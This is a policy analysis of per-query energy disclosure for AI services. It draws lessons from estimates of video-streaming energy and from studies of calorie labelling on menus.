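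That comparison assumes every model uses the same number of tokens, according to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. A model that writes twice as much as its rivals would use about twice the energy the comparison implies. The dashboard also assumes a PUE of 1.45, typical of American data centres, unless the user changes it. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres, so the default gives a result about a third higher than Google's figure would.

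Matching models by performance is sensible, but it can give wrong estimates without anyone outside the company noticing. Two models may perform alike even though one provider uses larger batches or more efficient chips. CLEER also can't test Google's disclosure. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly, so CLEER based its Gemini estimates on Google's published figure. If that figure were wrong, the estimates would be wrong too.

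Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive and one of Ebert's co-authors, told Heatmap News he hoped that providers who thought the estimates were wrong would "prove it with some actual data". Public estimates have the advantage of giving companies a reason to publish their real figures if these are better than the estimates, but companies with worse figures have good reason to stay silent.

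### Test-based labels and the reasoning gap

Hugging Face's AI Energy Score measures each model's energy use on the same type of chip rather than estimating it. Owners of closed models can have them tested in a secured environment, according to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*, but no outsider can make them do so.

The AI Energy Score test handles one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many together, which is called batching. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's footprint, describes this as choosing comparability over realism. The choice can greatly change the result. For Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, AI Energy Score measured an average of 1.72 Wh per query, while ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that imitates a busy service, measured a median of 0.04 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues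 attribute the high result to the lack of batching and other standard techniques.

The ranking could still be right if batching helped every model equally, but it may help smaller models more, because they leave more of the chip's memory free for larger batches. The test might therefore understate how much energy people save by choosing a smaller model.

The 30-fold average gap in energy use between reasoning models and others also comes from AI Energy Score. Ebert and colleagues report that some reasoning models used 150 to 700 times as much energy as the ordinary models they were built from. These models generated 300 to 800 times as many tokens, which probably explains most of the gap.

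Oviedo and colleagues' factor of 13 does not contradict this, because their ordinary answers had a median of 300 tokens. One model can write 300 times as much as another only if the other's answers are very short. A reasoning model that writes 6,000 tokens produces 300 times as many as an ordinary model that replies in 20, but only 20 times as many as one that replies in 300. Any single figure for the reasoning gap should therefore include the length of the ordinary answers used for comparison.

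Gaps this wide also cause problems for a label with five equal bands. Suppose ordinary models use between 1 and 3 units of energy and the most demanding reasoning model uses 30. Each band is then almost 6 units wide, so every ordinary model gets five stars, even if it uses three times as much energy as another. Separate scales for reasoning and ordinary models would avoid this.

### The spread among footprint calculators

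Online calculators let people estimate the energy their own queries use. Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan (2026), in *The Energy and Environmental Footprint of AI*, entered the same query into different calculators and got estimates for one model that varied 58-fold. The query didn't change, so the variation must come from the calculators' assumptions, including how large the model is and how busy its servers are.

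Elsworth and colleagues cite an estimate from EcoLogits, a widely used calculator, of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens. That is 8 to 29 times Google's figure for its median prompt, though the two figures are for different models.

A 58-fold error would be larger than almost any difference a user might want to act on. Someone choosing between a large model and one that uses a quarter of the energy could easily pick the wrong one if the two figures came from different calculators. Comparing figures from the same calculator is safer, because some of the errors affect both models equally.

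### Energy, tokens or chip-seconds

A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring a figure that is easier to measure than energy. The number of tokens is the simplest, because providers already count them for billing. Customers can check the number of visible tokens against the text they receive, but must trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens.

But the energy used per token varies between models. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an answer from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters takes 0.39 Wh, while one of similar length from the smaller Mixtral 8x22B takes 0.06 Wh. A user who saw only "300 tokens" for both would have no reason to switch. Price is not a reliable guide to energy use either, since the Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five comparisons.

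*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) explains that, even for a single model, the energy per token varies with the length of the question and answer, the batch size, the hardware and whether the server can reuse earlier results. Researchers also disagree on whether reading a token takes more energy than writing one. In the simplified version of Vartziotis and colleagues' method, a token in a question of up to about 2,000 tokens takes 1.2 times as much energy as a token in the answer. The analyst Simon Couch, whose numbers are in Bahi's database, estimates that a question token takes a fifth as much energy as an answer token. A law based on tokens would at least have to require separate counts for the question and the answer.

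*Chip-seconds* measure how much AI chip time an answer used, with the chips' time divided among the users sharing them. If the server in the earlier example has eight chips, the 500-token answer takes 0.4 chip-seconds at 10,000 tokens a second and 2 chip-seconds at 2,000. Chip-seconds reflect both the size of the model and how well the provider uses its machines, which a token count does not.

The disadvantage of counting chip-seconds is that a newer chip can do more in a second than an older one. Oviedo and colleagues cite tests in which one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips produced about three times as many tokens a second as the older H100. Upgrading would therefore cut the chip-seconds per answer by about two-thirds, but it would cut energy by less because the new chip draws more power. Chip-seconds from Google's own chips would not be comparable with either.

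Of the three units, only energy allows a fair comparison between different models on different hardware, but it also depends most on the measurement boundary. A sensible rule would require providers to disclose energy to users and to keep token counts and chip-seconds as evidence for the energy figure.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor cannot confirm the energy used for a single answer, because no meter reading exists to compare it with. But if the provider uses averages, the figures for all the answers in a month should add up to the electricity its machines used for those answers, including idle time and overheads. If the meters show 10 GWh and the disclosed figures add up to 7 GWh, the provider has left something out.

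A provider could pass this test and still mislead people by assigning too much energy to one model and too little to another. It could also label some machines that answer queries as training machines, which would shrink the total it has to explain. To catch either, the auditor would need records of which machines ran which model and when. Google's method depends on such records, so at least one large provider already keeps them.

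The auditor could also send test questions through an ordinary account and check that each figure matches the published rate for that model and number of tokens. This would catch a provider that shows users a smaller model's rate while running a larger one, as long as the auditor can see in the provider's records which model ran. To compare companies, the auditor could run a standard set of questions on each provider's servers and measure the power directly.

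All of these checks require the provider to state what its figure means. Garland and Heneghan suggest a minimum list:

- the task, and the number of tokens in the question and the answer
- whether the figure is a mean, a median or something else
- the model and the type of hardware
- how busy the servers were
- the boundary, the PUE and the allowance for spare machines
- the place and period behind any figure for emissions

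Most of this would not fit beside a chatbot's answer. A provider could publish it once for each model, update it monthly, and show users only the watt-hours.

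## The dispute over the energy used by video streaming

In October 2019, a widely quoted estimate implied that an hour of streaming video caused 3.2 kg of CO2 emissions. By December 2020, another estimate put the figure at 36 g, almost 90 times lower. A spreadsheet error explains much of the gap, and old data explains some of the rest. But the researchers also disagreed about how to divide the energy used by equipment that runs all day among the people who use it, and a disclosure rule for AI queries would have to settle the same question.

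### How the estimates fell

The high figure came from an interview with Maxime Efoui-Hess of the Shift Project, a French climate think tank, quoted in *Chill your Netflix habit, climate experts say* (Donovan, 2019). He said that watching a half-hour show caused emissions of 1.6 kg of CO2 equivalent, as much as driving 6.28 km. He meant an average for all online video, but the New York Post, Yahoo, Gizmodo and others repeated the figure as the footprint of half an hour of Netflix.

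George Kamiya, an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), checked the figure in February 2020. It implied that an hour of video used 6.1 kWh. He calculated that at this rate, Netflix's 165 million viewing hours a day would have used about 370 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year, more than the United Kingdom uses. Netflix had reported using 0.45 TWh in 2019. That total excludes viewers' televisions and internet connections, which Kamiya later estimated use about 95% of the energy, but even allowing for them, the 6.1 kWh figure was about 40 times too high. Kamiya then rebuilt the calculation from data centres, networks and viewing devices, and arrived at 0.12 to 0.24 kWh per hour.

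Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) replied point by point in June in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* They confirmed an error that Kamiya had suspected. The Shift Project meant to assume that video streams at 3 megabits per second, but its spreadsheet used 3 megabytes. A byte is eight bits, so the data estimate was eight times too high. The corrected figure was 0.2 kg per half hour.

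Kamiya also lowered his own estimate in December 2020, using newer research on networks. IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) gives the new figure as 36 g per hour, down from 82 g ten months earlier. The Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, published a European estimate in *Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), which its summary rounds to 55 g.

| Date | Estimate | Electricity per hour | CO2 equivalent per hour |
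|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Shift Project, interview | 6.1 kWh | 3,200 g |
| February 2020 | Kamiya, first version | 0.12 to 0.24 kWh | 56 to 114 g |
| June 2020 | Shift Project, corrected | 0.77 kWh | 400 g |
| December 2020 | Kamiya, revised | 0.077 kWh | 36 g |
| June 2021 | Carbon Trust, Europe | 0.188 kWh | 56 g |

The last two rows differ less in emissions than in energy use. The Carbon Trust's estimate for an hour of streaming is 2.4 times Kamiya's in electricity, but European electricity is cleaner than the world average. Within Europe, the same hour caused 76 g of emissions in Germany and 3 g in Sweden.

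The low estimates are also not fully independent of one another. Netflix provided seed funding for the Carbon Trust study, although the Carbon Trust kept full editorial control. The Carbon Trust consulted experts including Kamiya and Jens Malmodin of Ericsson, whose research on networks Kamiya relied on for his revision. A study by the French broadcasting regulator, Arcom (2024), found 6 to 57 g per hour of audio or video, depending on how people watch or listen. The Carbon Trust's average for France was 10 g, but that figure excluded the manufacture of devices and network equipment, so the two studies may not cover the same things. Fraunhofer FOKUS (2024), a German research institute, reviewed the literature and concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to compare the published values.

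### The error, the old data and the open disagreements

The interview figure was about 80 times Kamiya's revised estimate in energy terms. That factor splits roughly into 8 × 4 × 2.5.

The factor of 8 comes from confusing bits with bytes, which nobody disputes. The error had gone unnoticed because the Shift Project built its model to estimate the emissions of all online video. The model started from the total data that video sent across the internet, and used the streaming speed only to work out how long people's devices were on. Devices made up so little of the total that the error changed it by about 1%. When the news agency AFP interviewed Efoui-Hess, he answered by running the calculation in reverse, from half an hour of video to an amount of data, and the error then multiplied almost everything by eight. A model can therefore give a reasonable total but a badly wrong figure for a single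 use.

The factor of 4 comes from the energy networks use per gigabyte. The Shift Project assumed 0.488 kWh and Kamiya's first version 0.058 kWh. When Efoui Hess and Geist put Kamiya's figure into their corrected model, the result fell from 0.77 to about 0.19 kWh per hour, within his original range. Much of this difference is probably due to the age of the data. Kamiya traced the Shift Project's assumptions largely to a 2015 paper, and the energy networks use per gigabyte has halved about every two years since 2000. Mytton's *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon* describes a similar mistake in website calculators. Some use 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, the 2015 figure from a well-known paper's abstract, although the paper's trend gives 0.0065 kWh for 2020.

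Some of the difference came from scope. The Shift Project used a world average in which mobile networks, which need more energy per gigabyte, carried a third of the data. Mobile networks carried less than 10% of Netflix's data. Simon Fraser University's *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?* accepts some of Kamiya's criticism but objects that he considered only Netflix. The objection is fair if his figure is used for all streaming, since Netflix has its own highly efficient delivery system, but the headlines he was checking were about Netflix.

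The remaining 2.5 comes from newer data on Netflix's servers and from Kamiya's switch to calculating network energy per hour of viewing instead of per gigabyte.

The two sides also disagreed about how much electricity data centres use. The IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 198 TWh in 2018, while the Shift Project's estimate was about 500 TWh. Two other groups estimated about 300 and 400 TWh. Calculation alone could not settle the disagreement, because many operators do not publish their consumption.

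### Average and marginal energy

The usual way to calculate a network's share of the energy is to divide its total electricity use by the data it carries. This average per gigabyte suggests that someone who downloads half as much causes half the energy use. But network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or not. Energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet criticised this proportional assumption in a 2021 commentary in the journal *Joule*. Tasoff (2021) reports in *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* that they compared a network to a train, which needs little extra energy when twice as many people board. In their data, traffic on the networks of Telefónica and Cogent more than tripled after 2016, while energy use fell by 2.4% at Telefónica and by half at Cogent.

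Malmodin's alternative, the *power model*, separates the constant power of a network from the small part that rises with traffic. The difference is easy to see with the Carbon Trust's inputs for an hour of high-definition video over fixed broadband, leaving out the home router. The hour takes 3 GB of data, and the average for 2020 is 6.5 Wh per gigabyte:

**average energy = 3 GB × 6.5 Wh = 19.5 Wh**

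For the marginal energy, what matters is the speed at which the data arrives, which is 6.67 megabits per second. On a 75-megabit line, that is 8.9% of the capacity. The core network, which carries data over long distances, draws an extra 0.03 watts for each megabit per second. The access network, which connects homes to it, draws an extra 0.02 watts for each percent of the line's capacity:

**marginal energy = (6.67 × 0.03 W + 8.9 × 0.02 W) × 1 hour = 0.38 Wh**

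The average is about 50 times the marginal figure. Both can be correct, because 19.5 Wh is the hour's share of all the energy the network uses, and 0.38 Wh is how much less energy the network would have used if the viewer had not streamed.

A full power model also assigns each user part of the constant power. The Carbon Trust divides the constant power among the devices in use on a line, then triples the result to cover the hours when nobody is online. This brings the network's emissions to about 1 g per hour, compared with about 6 g under the average method.

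The choice of method matters most when someone uses the figure to make a decision. Suppose a viewer switches from 4K, at 7 GB per hour, to standard definition, at 1 GB. For an hour of viewing, the average method shows a network saving of 39 Wh, while the power model shows less than 1 Wh. The Carbon Trust's average method also assigns the router 25 Wh per gigabyte, so the switch appears to save another 150 Wh, although the router draws a steady 10 watts and cannot use more than 10 Wh in an hour. A label based on averages would show this viewer a total saving of 189 Wh, almost none of which would be real in the short run.

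Energy use depends more on traffic in mobile networks than in fixed ones. In a presentation on network energy use, Jukka Manner argues that this is because radio capacity is limited and operators plan around data volumes. With the Carbon Trust's inputs, the same 3 GB over a 4G connection adds about 10 Wh, 27 times as much as on the fixed line. The average method gives 300 Wh, so it still greatly overstates the immediate saving from avoiding that traffic.

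In the abstract of a 2024 article in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*, Mytton, Malmodin and Dag Lundén conclude that energy per gigabyte is "insufficient" for accurate estimates of the energy networks actually use. Mytton reproduces the abstract in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*.

### The case for an average

The main argument for averages is that companies build networks to meet demand. One more viewer tonight adds almost nothing to energy use, but if millions of people watch in 4K every evening, operators will install more equipment, which will draw power all day. Simon Fraser University (2021) compares this to air travel, where the aim is to keep extra planes out of the sky. A flight still leaves if one passenger stays at home, but it may be cancelled if many do.

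Recent totals give this argument some support. Arcep reports that the main French telecoms operators' emissions rose by 4% in 2023, while France's total fell by 5.8%, and attributes the rise to growing digital use. Analysys Mason's *Telco energy consumption keeps rising* (2026) found that operators used 44% less energy per unit of traffic in 2024 than in 2021, but more energy overall. Telefónica's almost flat consumption doesn't prove that extra traffic uses no energy, because its consumption might have fallen much further with the same new equipment and no growth in traffic.

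Averages also have the practical advantage of adding up to the total electricity used. When the Carbon Trust compared the power model with the electricity use that operators reported, the model accounted for only about 60% of the energy used by fixed networks and 70% for mobile networks. If every company used the model for its accounts, a large part of the electricity would not be assigned to any company. This may be why the power model has not replaced averages. Scope3, which measures the emissions of online advertising, dropped the power model for measurements from October 2025 to match an industry standard.

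Neither method accounts for demand at the busiest time, which is what drives expansion. An hour of video at nine in the evening might require new equipment, while an hour at four in the morning does not. A figure that reflected this would be higher than the marginal one in the evening and close to it at night, but operators rarely publish the detailed data needed to calculate it. An average is thus a reasonable basis for annual accounts and for long-term habits shared by many people, but a poor guide to what one person saves by changing one setting.

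### The French duty on internet providers

France already requires a similar calculation. Since 2022, a 2020 law against waste, known as AGEC, has required internet providers to tell subscribers the greenhouse gas equivalent of the data they use. DecarboSolution's *The specific impact of digital activities and services in the GHG inventory®*, a commercial guide, describes the aim as making consumers aware of the environmental effects of their digital habits.

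In its simplest form, such a conversion is a multiplication:

**emissions shown = gigabytes used × grams of CO2 equivalent per gigabyte**

If the factor were 20 g per gigabyte, an invented figure, a household that used 200 GB in a month would see 4 kg. Greenspector's *What impact does the network have on digital services?* notes that a gigabyte has a lower impact on a fixed network than on a mobile one, so the two need separate factors. The French environmental agency ADEME worked with the operators and Arcep on a common method, *Methodological standard for the environmental assessment for Internet Service Provision (ISP)* (2023). It uses life-cycle assessment, which covers making the equipment as well as running it.

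A single factor per gigabyte is an average, so it does not show how much energy a household saves by using less data. If the household cuts its use to 100 GB, its reported emissions fall from 4 kg to 2 kg, though on a fixed line the electricity used would hardly change that month. A provider could instead show a large fixed amount for the connection and a small amount for each gigabyte. This would be closer to how the network uses energy, but the total would barely change with the household's use, so it would give people little reason to cut back. An AI provider with high fixed energy use would face the same choice between a figure that changes with use and one that reflects what users' choices save now.

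A figure for internet access also covers only part of the energy that people use online. The Carbon Trust estimates that the screen accounts for 46% of the energy used in an average hour of streaming, and the network, excluding the router, for about 10%. Watching on a laptop instead of a 50-inch television would save close to 80 Wh an hour, but a figure based on data use would not change. Choosing a lower resolution could cut that figure sharply while saving far less energy.

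ADEME's *Evaluation of the environmental footprint of internet service provisioning in France*, a joint project with the providers Orange, Bouygues Telecom, SFR and Iliad, measured 16 kinds of environmental impact, for the whole country and per subscriber. It assessed the networks, not whether the duty to inform subscribers has changed what they do. Operators' emissions rose in 2023, but this doesn't show that the duty failed, since data use might have grown even faster without it. A randomised trial among one provider's customers could measure the effect.

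### What carries over to AI servers

Unit errors and old data are as much a risk for AI as for streaming. AI figures may go out of date even faster, since Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Disclosed figures should therefore be dated, and a law should require regular updates.

The argument over network energy matters much less for a text query. Mytton uses the 2020 average for fixed networks to calculate 0.0065 Wh for a one-megabyte web page, and a text answer is usually far smaller. Even a megabyte would add less than 3% to Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. The user's device matters more. A laptop that draws 20 watts uses about 0.33 Wh in one minute, so reading an answer may take more electricity than producing it.

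The gap between average and marginal energy is also much smaller for AI servers, because AI chips draw much more power when working than when idle. Mytton notes that servers have become better at matching their power to their load, while networks have a high baseline and vary little. Suppose an AI server draws 3 kW with no queries and 7 kW when producing 10,000 tokens a second, with power rising evenly in between. At full load, the average is 0.7 joules per token and each extra token takes 0.4 joules, so the average is 1.75 times the marginal figure, instead of 50 times. At a tenth of full load, the server draws 3.4 kW for 1,000 tokens a second, so the average rises to 3.4 joules per token and the ratio to 8.5.

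These numbers are invented, and batching makes energy use on real servers less regular, since an extra query that joins a half-empty batch may add very little. Still, on a busy service, someone who asks for a shorter answer probably saves a substantial part of the energy that an average figure suggests, while a viewer who gives up 4K on a fixed line saves almost none of what the average for streaming suggests.

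The argument about capacity applies fully to AI. AI companies buy chips and build data centres for the demand they expect, so a lasting change in how people use AI could affect how much they build. This and the smaller gap make an average easier to defend for AI than for broadband.

Kamiya's scaling test exposed other bad estimates besides the Shift Project's. A British television programme claimed that streams of the song "Despacito" had used 1.66 kWh per viewing hour. At that rate, according to the IEA commentary, YouTube alone would use more electricity than all the world's data centres and data networks combined. The test worked for Netflix only because Netflix had published its yearly electricity use. Outsiders could check an AI company's per-query figure in the same way if the company published its total annual electricity use and number of queries, as Ebert and colleagues propose.

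## Calorie counts and nutrition labels: what diners and shoppers did

Calorie counts on menus closely parallel per-query disclosure because both put a number beside an inexpensive choice that people make often. A diner sees "450" next to a muffin, much as a chatbot user would see "0.3 Wh" under an answer. In both cases, the number doesn't change the price, one choice hardly matters, and any benefit comes from many small changes added together. New York City began requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts in 2008. The United States followed nationwide in 2018 and England in 2022.

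The biggest difference is that extra calories affect the person who eats them, while the electricity for an AI answer mostly affects other people, so a chatbot user has less personal reason to act. Menus also show calorie counts before people order, with the alternatives side by side, and many diners know roughly how many calories they need in a day. A figure under a finished AI answer has none of these advantages. On the other hand, a smaller AI model sometimes gives an equally good answer, while a lighter meal can leave someone hungry. Overall, disclosure is probably more likely to change behaviour with calories than with AI queries.

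### Coffee and fast food in New York

*Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) used sales records supplied by Starbucks from before and after New York required calorie counts on menus. It analysed more than 100 million transactions at 222 shops in New York and 94 in Boston and Philadelphia, where menus had no counts. Calories per transaction in New York fell by 6% relative to the other two cities, from 247 to 232. The reduction lasted until the data ended, ten months after the rule took effect.

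Almost all of the reduction came from food. Food calories fell by 14% and drink calories by only 0.3%, possibly because customers had underestimated the calories in food and overestimated those in drinks. About three-quarters of the reduction came from people buying fewer food items, and the rest from people choosing lower-calorie ones. Customers visited as often as before. Regular customers with a Starbucks card who had averaged more than 250 calories per transaction cut that average by 26%.

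In 2009, Seattle's rule exempted the pastry case, and food calories there did not fall, which suggests that calorie counts have to appear next to the item to change what people buy. Starbucks had published its counts in brochures and online long before the New York rule, but Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of fast-food restaurants in which only 0.1% of customers looked at such material. An AI company that put its energy figures on a separate web page might reach similarly few users.

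Calorie counts could work by teaching customers something new or by reminding them of something they already know. Surveys in Seattle suggested that the reminder mattered more. Customers there came to give calories more weight, but their guesses of the calories in their own drinks did not improve measurably more than those of customers in San Francisco, which had no counts. Evidence from 884 cardholders who used shops both in and outside New York suggested that learning mattered more. After seeing the counts in the city, they also bought fewer calories in shops that did not show them, though this estimate is imprecise. An energy figure for AI queries would have to appear every time if it worked mainly as a reminder, but if it worked mainly by teaching, users who had seen a reasoning model's figure once might remember it.

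Elsewhere in New York, some customers said they used the counts, but their receipts showed no change. In *Calorie Labeling And Food Choices*, Elbel, Kersh and colleagues (2009) collected 1,156 receipts outside McDonald's, Burger King, Wendy's and KFC restaurants, 14 in low-income parts of New York and five in Newark, a nearby city without the rule. About four weeks after the rule began, 54% of the New York customers said they had noticed the counts, and 27.7% of those, or about 15% of all New York customers, said the information had influenced their choice. Most of that 15% said they had bought fewer calories.

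The average New York order rose from 825 to 846 calories, while Newark's rose from 823 to 826. Neither change was statistically significant. Even the people who said the calorie counts had influenced them did not buy fewer calories. Surveys that ask AI users whether an energy figure changed their behaviour could likewise overstate its effect.

The study could easily have missed a small effect. A 6% reduction, like the one at Starbucks, would have been about 50 calories, and Elbel and colleagues accept that a larger sample might have shown a fall. Bollinger and colleagues also question the study's timing, because some chains had posted their calorie counts before Elbel's team collected the first receipts in July 2008.

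### Whether the reduction lasts

People may react to a new number and then stop noticing it. This seems to have happened at a fast-food franchise in the southern United States that added calorie counts in April 2017. Orders fell by 60 calories at first, or about 4%, but the reduction shrank to 23 calories over the next year, according to a summary in *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks*.

A longer study of the franchise casts doubt on this pattern. *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* (Petimar et al., 2021) analysed 67 million transactions at 104 restaurants over four years, including two years with calorie counts. A later review reports the result as an average fall of 73 calories, or 4.7%, which is larger than the initial drop in the earlier study.

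However, this estimate depends on a forecast. The average order contained 1,486 calories before labelling, 1,483 in the first year after it and 1,465 in the second. The 73-calorie fall is therefore mostly a fall from the level the researchers' model predicted, about 1,550 calories, and not from what people had been buying. The researchers assumed that orders would have kept growing, and they had no comparison restaurants to test this. If orders would otherwise have stayed level, the reduction was only 3 calories in the first year and 21 in the second.

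*Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants* (Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on whether the effect lasts. It studied 2,329 restaurants in a Mexican-style chain, comparing those that posted calorie counts with those that did not. Customers bought 22 fewer calories per transaction from the third to the twelfth month of labelling and 25 fewer in the second year. Together with the Starbucks data, this suggests that the effect, though small, can last.

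### England's 2022 rule

Since 6 April 2022, restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to show the calories in each unpackaged item and state that adults need around 2,000 calories a day. For *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* (2024), Polden, Jones and colleagues surveyed 6,578 customers of about 330 outlets in four areas, roughly half in late 2021 and half in late 2022.

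A survey of customers before and after England's calorie-labelling rule found no detectable change in the calories they bought or ate. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, customers bought 11 more calories under the rule (95% confidence interval: 27 fewer to 50 more) and ate 19 more (15 fewer to 52 more). The survey had no comparison group, and its first round took place soon after England lifted its Covid restrictions, so other changes could have hidden a small reduction.

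Few customers used the calorie counts, which helps explain the result. The share who noticed the counts rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, but only 22% of those who noticed them in 2022 used them. Users made up about 6% of all customers, up from 2% before the rule, and most of them wanted fewer calories. If the rule caused this whole increase, and each new user who wanted a lighter meal cut 150 calories, the average order would fall by only about 5 calories, or 0.5%. The 150-calorie cut is an assumption, and a generous one.

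Many businesses also complied only partly with the rule. Polden and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of outlets showed calorie counts after the rule began, but only 15% met every requirement, including those on clear and legible display. A law that required an energy figure without specifying its size and position could lead to the same problem.

*Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* suggests that the rule caused only part of the increase in people noticing nutrition information. It compared survey answers from England with those from places without a similar rule. The share of people in England who did so rose to 25.8% in 2022, but the increase was only 4.8 percentage points greater than in the other places.

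The newest evaluation covers the whole country. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people in Great Britain. It compares all purchases away from home in England with purchases from smaller businesses in Scotland and Wales. It leaves large chains out of the comparison group because many had added calorie counts throughout Britain.

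The central estimate was an immediate fall of 4%, but the interval ran from a fall of 20% to a rise of 12%, too wide to distinguish a small benefit from none. The researchers had to estimate the calories in 69% of products, which adds to the uncertainty. Large chains supplied only about 39% of the calories that people in England bought away from home before the rule, so a 2% cut at those chains would have lowered the total by less than 1%.

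Results were similar in workplace cafeterias. *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) examined sales at 142 of them, and Kalbus and colleagues report that it found no change in calories purchased. These results don't rule out a benefit from changes to menus and recipes, which can lower calories even if customers ignore the numbers.

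### The pooled estimate

The best available estimate is that calorie counts reduce the calories people choose by about 2%. It comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. In *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) combined 16 randomised trials with 9,850 participants. To average trials of different kinds, they converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how much meals vary. The average reduction was 0.06 standard deviations.

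To turn this back into calories, they assumed an average meal of 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185:

**reduction = 0.06 × 185 = 11 calories, or 1.8% of the meal**

The 95% interval runs from 1% to 2.5%. Clarke and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as high, meaning that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in it. Half of the 16 trials took place in restaurants, cafeterias or shops, so Kalbus and colleagues are wrong to object that most took place in laboratories. The trials in restaurants, cafeterias and shops also carried most of the weight in the average. A stronger objection is that the longest trials lasted only 13 weeks, so the high rating is little evidence of whether the effect lasts.

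The review also estimates, with low certainty, that people eat 35 fewer calories (5.9%) per meal when food has calorie labels. All eight trials took place in laboratories, most had possible weaknesses in their methods, and participants saw the labels for less than a day. This larger figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a law would achieve.

Cochrane's previous review, from 2018, estimated from three low-quality studies that labelling reduced the calories bought by 47 per meal. The UK's Department of Health used an estimate from that earlier work when it assessed the likely effects of a labelling rule, according to *Energy (calorie) labelling for healthier selection and consumption of food or alcohol*. The new review's estimate, 11 calories, is less than a quarter as large. Polden and colleagues' interval for England excludes a fall of 47 calories but easily includes one of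 11, so their result is compatible with the new review.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in study size explain much of the disagreement. *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald’s restaurant menus* used receipts from McDonald's, which added calorie counts voluntarily in 2012, and from five chains that did not.

| Study | Setting | Data | Change in calories bought |
|---|---|---|---|
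| Bollinger and colleagues | Starbucks, New York | Over 100 million transactions | 6% fall |
| Petimar and colleagues | Fast-food franchise, southern US | 67 million transactions | 4.7% below forecast |
| Rummo and colleagues | Mexican-style chain, US | 2,329 restaurants | Fall of 25 calories |
| Elbel and colleagues | Four fast-food chains, New York | 1,156 receipts | None detected |
| McDonald's study | Six chains, New England | 2,971 adults | None detected; interval from −112 to +75 calories |
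| Polden and colleagues | Many chains, England | 6,578 customers | None detected; interval from −27 to +50 calories |
| Kalbus and colleagues | All food bought away from home, England | About 7,500 people | None detected; interval from −20% to +12% |

The studies that found a reduction used a company's own sales records. The others had far fewer purchases, and restaurant orders vary so much that a small change is hard to detect. Polden and colleagues calculated that they needed about 3,440 customers in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 47 calories. Because the number needed rises with the square of the precision, detecting a fall of 11 calories would take about 18 times as many people, or some 63,000 per round. A trial of per-query disclosure would have the same problem, because energy use also varies greatly between AI users. Only a provider is likely to have enough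 data to detect a 2% saving.

Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because the large datasets each came from a single chain. *Improving food environments and tackling obesity*, a review that included 19 earlier studies of menu labelling, found that studies covering several chains generally detected no effect. The two studies that did detect an effect each covered a single chain. One of them reported a fall of 151 calories, based on only 648 purchases. That is so much larger than the pooled estimate that chance may have exaggerated it. Starbucks might also be an unusually favourable case for labelling.

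One reason is that a muffin is easy to give up because the customer still gets the coffee, while someone who goes to a burger restaurant for lunch has come for the meal. Starbucks customers rated calories as less important than taste or price even after seeing the counts, and most kept their usual drink. The nearest equivalent for AI may be an optional extra such as a reasoning mode, which a user can turn off for a simple question and still get a useful answer.

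The share of customers who notice calorie counts also varies with the setting. More than half noticed them in Elbel and colleagues' New York sample, compared with about a third in Polden and colleagues' English one. Even online, many customers miss them. Kalbus and colleagues cite research in which only 23% of takeaway customers had noticed calorie labels when ordering online in the past, and 26% of those had used them to cut calories. So about 6% of all customers had noticed the labels and used them to cut calories, about the same share as in the English outlets.

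Income and education might explain some of the gap between Starbucks and the fast-food chains. The reduction at Starbucks was larger in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods, and English customers with less education were less likely to notice or use the counts. But Kalbus and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials that found the effect did not differ by socioeconomic status.

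### Supermarket labels and the gap with the laboratory

In *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial of four nutrition labels on packaged food in 60 French supermarkets. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products and analysed almost 1.7 million purchases. On average, the labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

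This ratio compares the labels' effect on the nutritional quality of purchases in the laboratory studies with their estimated effect in the supermarkets. The researchers measured quality with the FSA score, which gives a product points for its nutritional content. In an invented example, a label that improved the average score by 1.7 points in a laboratory and 0.1 in a shop would give a ratio of 17.

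Small errors can change this ratio a lot because the effect in the shops is close to zero. If the true improvement in the example were 0.05 points, the ratio would be 34, and if it were 0.15, about 11. The trial is strong evidence that laboratory effects can be far too large, but its ratio of 17 can't be used to convert laboratory results in general.

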